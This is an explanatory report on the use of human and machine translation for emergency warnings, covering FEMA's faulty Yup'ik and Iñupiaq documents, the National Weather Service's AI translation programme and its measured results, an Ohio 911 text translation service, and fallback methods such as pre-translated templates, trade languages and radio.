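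In September 2022, Typhoon Merbok damaged homes and fishing camps in western Alaska. About 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, nearly half the population, learn Yugtun (Central Yup'ik) before English, and about 3,000 people farther north speak Iñupiaq. FEMA, the US disaster agency, paid a California company, Accent on Languages, $27,800 to translate instructions on how to apply for aid.

Speakers of both languages found the documents unintelligible. KTOO's *FEMA sent 'unintelligible' disaster relief information to Alaska Native people* quotes Gary Holton, a linguist who documented Alaska Native languages for 20 years and recognised whole phrases from a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the 1940s. Where the English had "State News Desk", the translation read, "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". One Iñupiaq brochure was in the script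 of Inuktitut, a language of north-eastern Canada, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

Nothing in the reporting shows that the company used AI, and its chief executive declined to explain the mistakes. A FEMA spokesperson suspected from the start that the documents were wrong, but doesn't speak Yup'ik. FEMA still sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. One Yup'ik reader could have stopped the documents before they went out. Some translations were also up to two weeks late.

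The reporting led to a civil rights investigation, and the company reimbursed FEMA. FEMA now uses only Alaska-based companies for Alaska Native languages and gives priority to those in the disaster area. It also requires a second quality check of every translation and says it consults tribal partners about which languages people need.

After the remains of Typhoon Halong hit the same region in October 2025, the dispute was about AI. High Country News reported that Prisma International was seeking translators who would use a computer-assisted translation tool, a program that typically suggests translations or reuses stored ones. Several Yup'ik speakers said a Prisma representative had contacted them and described the company as a FEMA contractor.

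FEMA declined to say whether it planned to hire Prisma in Alaska, and Prisma did not respond to questions. Prisma is based in Minneapolis, so hiring it directly would be hard to reconcile with FEMA's rule on Alaska-based companies. In *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*, from the radio station KYUK, the reporter Annie Rosenthal describes concerns about accuracy and data sovereignty among the people she interviewed. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at KYUK, would gladly have translated for FEMA but had questions about Prisma and doubted that AI could build Yup'ik words correctly.

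FEMA did not directly answer questions about whether it has rules on AI or Indigenous data. Its second check should catch gibberish whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the rules FEMA has described don't settle whether a contractor may use AI or keep the translators' corrections to train the contractor's own system. None of the reporting shows that FEMA issued AI-translated documents after Halong.

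### How the National Weather Service chooses languages

The US National Weather Service has the best-documented programme of AI translation for emergencies. According to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, 2026), the agency uses census data to decide which languages to prioritise. A language gets priority if at least 200,000 people speak it at home and report speaking English less than very well, and if these people make up more than 35 per cent of its speakers.

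The ten languages on the 2026 list are Arabic, Chinese, French, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese. The second condition favours languages whose speakers are most likely to misunderstand an English warning, rather than simply the largest groups. Local needs also count. Samoan isn't on the list, but the service already translates into it, and its office in Pago Pago, American Samoa, was one of the first to publish AI translations.

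A national threshold of 200,000 speakers excludes small languages however great the local need. Yugtun has only about 10,000 first-language speakers, but they are nearly half the people in their region. According to PreventionWeb, Boston must translate public information into any language spoken by 5 per cent of its population or 1,000 people, whichever is less. Yugtun would easily qualify under a similar rule.

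A lower threshold wouldn't produce a translation system, though. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that the programme cannot yet meet every group's needs, and that Indigenous and Alaska Native languages are especially difficult because they are mainly oral and lack large collections of text. For each new language, the agency starts by training a model on 60,000 to 80,000 words of translated weather text. A translator working at 2,500 words a day would need about five weeks to produce this, so the obstacle for a language like Yugtun is partly money and finding willing translators.

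### What the Weather Service has measured

The clearest result is that forecasters save time. The table shows how long bilingual forecasters in San Juan took to translate two hurricane-season bulletins.

| Bulletin | By hand | With AI, 2022 | With AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

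The reported accuracy of 95 per cent in 2022 and 99 per cent in 2023 measures how closely the model's suggested words match the forecaster's edited text. Forecasters see the suggestions as they work and may accept wording they wouldn't have chosen, which raises the score. The agency also can't calculate this score for translations that go out without human review, which are the riskiest.

For those, a second model translates the text back into English, and a program compares the result with the original. This method can reject a good translation. In one example, the machine's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translation, but it came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and got a BLEU score of 6.6, when anything below 15 counts as bad. BLEU is known to be unreliable for such short phrases. The method can also approve a poor translation,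 such as the Puerto Rican word *tronada*, which would presumably come back correctly as "thunderstorm" although Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise it.

The public website marks AI translations with a warning that they may contain errors and omissions, and readers can rate them with a thumbs up or down. The study does not yet analyse these ratings. Research has also begun on how Spanish speakers respond to AI and human warnings.

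Even good translations don't reach many people who speak languages other than English. The Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, according to GAO, but most of its radio and television alerts are in English only. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local agencies sent most of their phone alerts, which may include evacuation orders, in English only. The Weather Service's text systems handle only basic Latin characters, so they can't send Chinese script, and even the agency's Spanish phone alerts have to avoid some accented letters. A Vietnamese speaker may therefore have to know about a website and open it to see a warning that an English speaker's phone displays automatically.

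The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, will require carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028. The templates will help with standard messages but can't identify a particular flooded bridge or street.

In April 2025 the agency stopped its automated translations because its contract with the translation company had lapsed. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) reports that the agency reinstated the contract on 24 April and expected service to resume by 28 April. GAO found in January 2026 that the agency had not set measurable goals for the translation project or stated what money and staff it needs. The agency's parent organisation agreed to write a better plan.

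### What emergency managers use

Less is known about local agencies. For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), Foubert, Park and colleagues interviewed 32 emergency managers across the United States and collected 136 ways they use or would like to use AI. The interviewees described short staffing, shrinking budgets and expensive commercial products that do only one narrow job. Offices like these have an obvious reason to use a free translation app. Bansal and colleagues cite this study and another from 2026, by Wilson and colleagues, as evidence that American crisis managers already use machine translation. Interviews can show what people do and want, but not how common a practice is or whether it works.

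Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but experts think that many state and local staff use it anyway (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). In October 2026 an emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's incorrect graphic of the winds expected from Hurricane Isaias, and a meteorologist spotted the error. Few people in a county office could spot an error in a Somali message, and if staff use a chatbot unofficially, the agency may have no record of which translations to check.

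Official adoption can also go wrong, as at the Ohio 911 centre, which bought a service that translates text messages in 55 languages. In September 2025, a university linguist and a team that supports immigrant crime victims visited the centre. Two members of the team tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems with it.

The service accepted only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. Messages in non-Latin scripts also worked on only one phone network. The service did not support some of the county's most common languages, and press coverage did not list the languages it did support.

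The supplier had given the centre no test results, and no human translator reviewed the output. The dispatcher sees both the original message and its translation, but the person texting sees neither the translation nor the detected language, and doesn't learn that a machine is involved. The supplier said it aimed to shorten response times, but nobody was measuring them. The evidence comes from one visit and two languages, so it can't give an error rate for the service, but the limits on script and dialect apply to every message.

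### Fallbacks

Human translators remain the most reliable choice when an agency can find them and someone checks their work. Agencies can also use them before a disaster. Ayvazyan and colleagues recommend translating message templates ahead of time, so that staff only have to fill in the place, time and hazard. Santa Barbara County, California, does this with a spreadsheet that assembles messages from translated parts. Local people whom the county calls "cultural brokers" check that the messages will make sense to their communities. Templates fail when an event doesn't fit them, so the county would still need a translator on call.

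Another option is a regional trade language, such as Swahili in East Africa, which people use with speakers of other languages. Bird (2022), in *Local languages, third spaces, and other high-resource scenarios*, argues against treating every small language as a large one that merely lacks data. Local languages serve different purposes from these contact languages, so the best tool for reaching a village may be one for its contact language. *Omnilingual MT* makes a related point about human translation. Spanish is a better partner language than English for K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, because K'iche' speakers are more likely to know Spanish.

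Issuing warnings in a trade language works well if most people at risk understand it. Bansal and colleagues warn of the harm where they don't, even if the language is official. People who learned it at school or through trade will understand the warning, but those who had little schooling or rarely leave home may not. An agency should find out who speaks the trade language before relying on it, and arrange for local people to pass the message on. In Australia, community members already explain bushfire warnings aloud in their own languages.

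Simplified English reaches only people who know some English, but clearer writing also improves translations made from it. Ayvazyan and colleagues favor putting most of the effort into the original text. The earthquake slogan "Drop, cover and hold on" is short and memorable in English, but ChatGPT's Chinese for "drop" can mean lying face down, which is dangerous in an earthquake. Asking ChatGPT to improve its own translation did not fix the error. "Sit or crawl on the floor" would be easier to translate correctly.

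Voice messages and radio work well for languages that people speak more than they write. Santa Barbara makes audio versions of its messages for Indigenous languages without a written form. KYUK, the station that exposed the Alaska documents, employs a Yup'ik translator. A radio announcer can reach people without smartphones, but can't easily answer their questions or warn only one street. Radio warnings also depend on good translation, as was clear in Saragosa.

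### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

Imperfect translation is most justified when there is no alternative. If a message arrives in a language that nobody on duty reads, even a rough translation may reveal that someone is trapped, and the dispatcher can ask a question to check. Machine translation is also fast and covers more languages than any single office could staff. Ayvazyan and colleagues note that members of minority communities often choose a machine over an interpreter they don't know. Bansal and colleagues argue that responders have to use whatever works when lives are at risk.

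One objection to these systems is that people can often get a human interpreter without them. The Ohio centre already had interpreters for voice calls, but a local news report presented the text service as a replacement. Someone who believes that report might text a system that can't read their dialect instead of calling and speaking through a trained interpreter. Buying software can also make an agency feel that it has solved the problem, which weakens the argument for paying interpreters.

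Another objection concerns responsibility. In the Spanish part of the earthquake experiment, students discussed the late and vague warnings before the 2024 floods in Valencia. One argued that if ChatGPT alone had written them, nobody would be at fault except whoever wrote the prompt. People can also misplace their trust. Chinese-speaking students often preferred ChatGPT's revised doorway instruction to their own, although the revision was still unclear. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its fluent style hid the problem.

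Whether machine translation is better than none depends on the language. In Microsoft's translations from Lingala, human readers found about eleven usable sentences for every critical error. Those translations are better than none unless one critical error does more harm than eleven usable sentences do good. For Dinka, the readers found more critical errors than usable sentences, so a responder would do better to look for a Dinka speaker than to act on the machine translation.

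It also matters whether anyone can notice a mistake. *LLMs in the Real World* recommends showing the translation and the detected language to the person texting 911 as well as to the dispatcher, because the texter may know enough English to spot an error. It also proposes minimum policies adapted from the SAFE-AI Task Force, a group that writes guidance on AI interpreting. Users should be able to refuse machine translation, switch to a human interpreter at any point and report errors, and the provider should publish quality results. The Ohio centre's service met few of these conditions, and the paper suggests that 911 may not be the best place to try out automatic translation.
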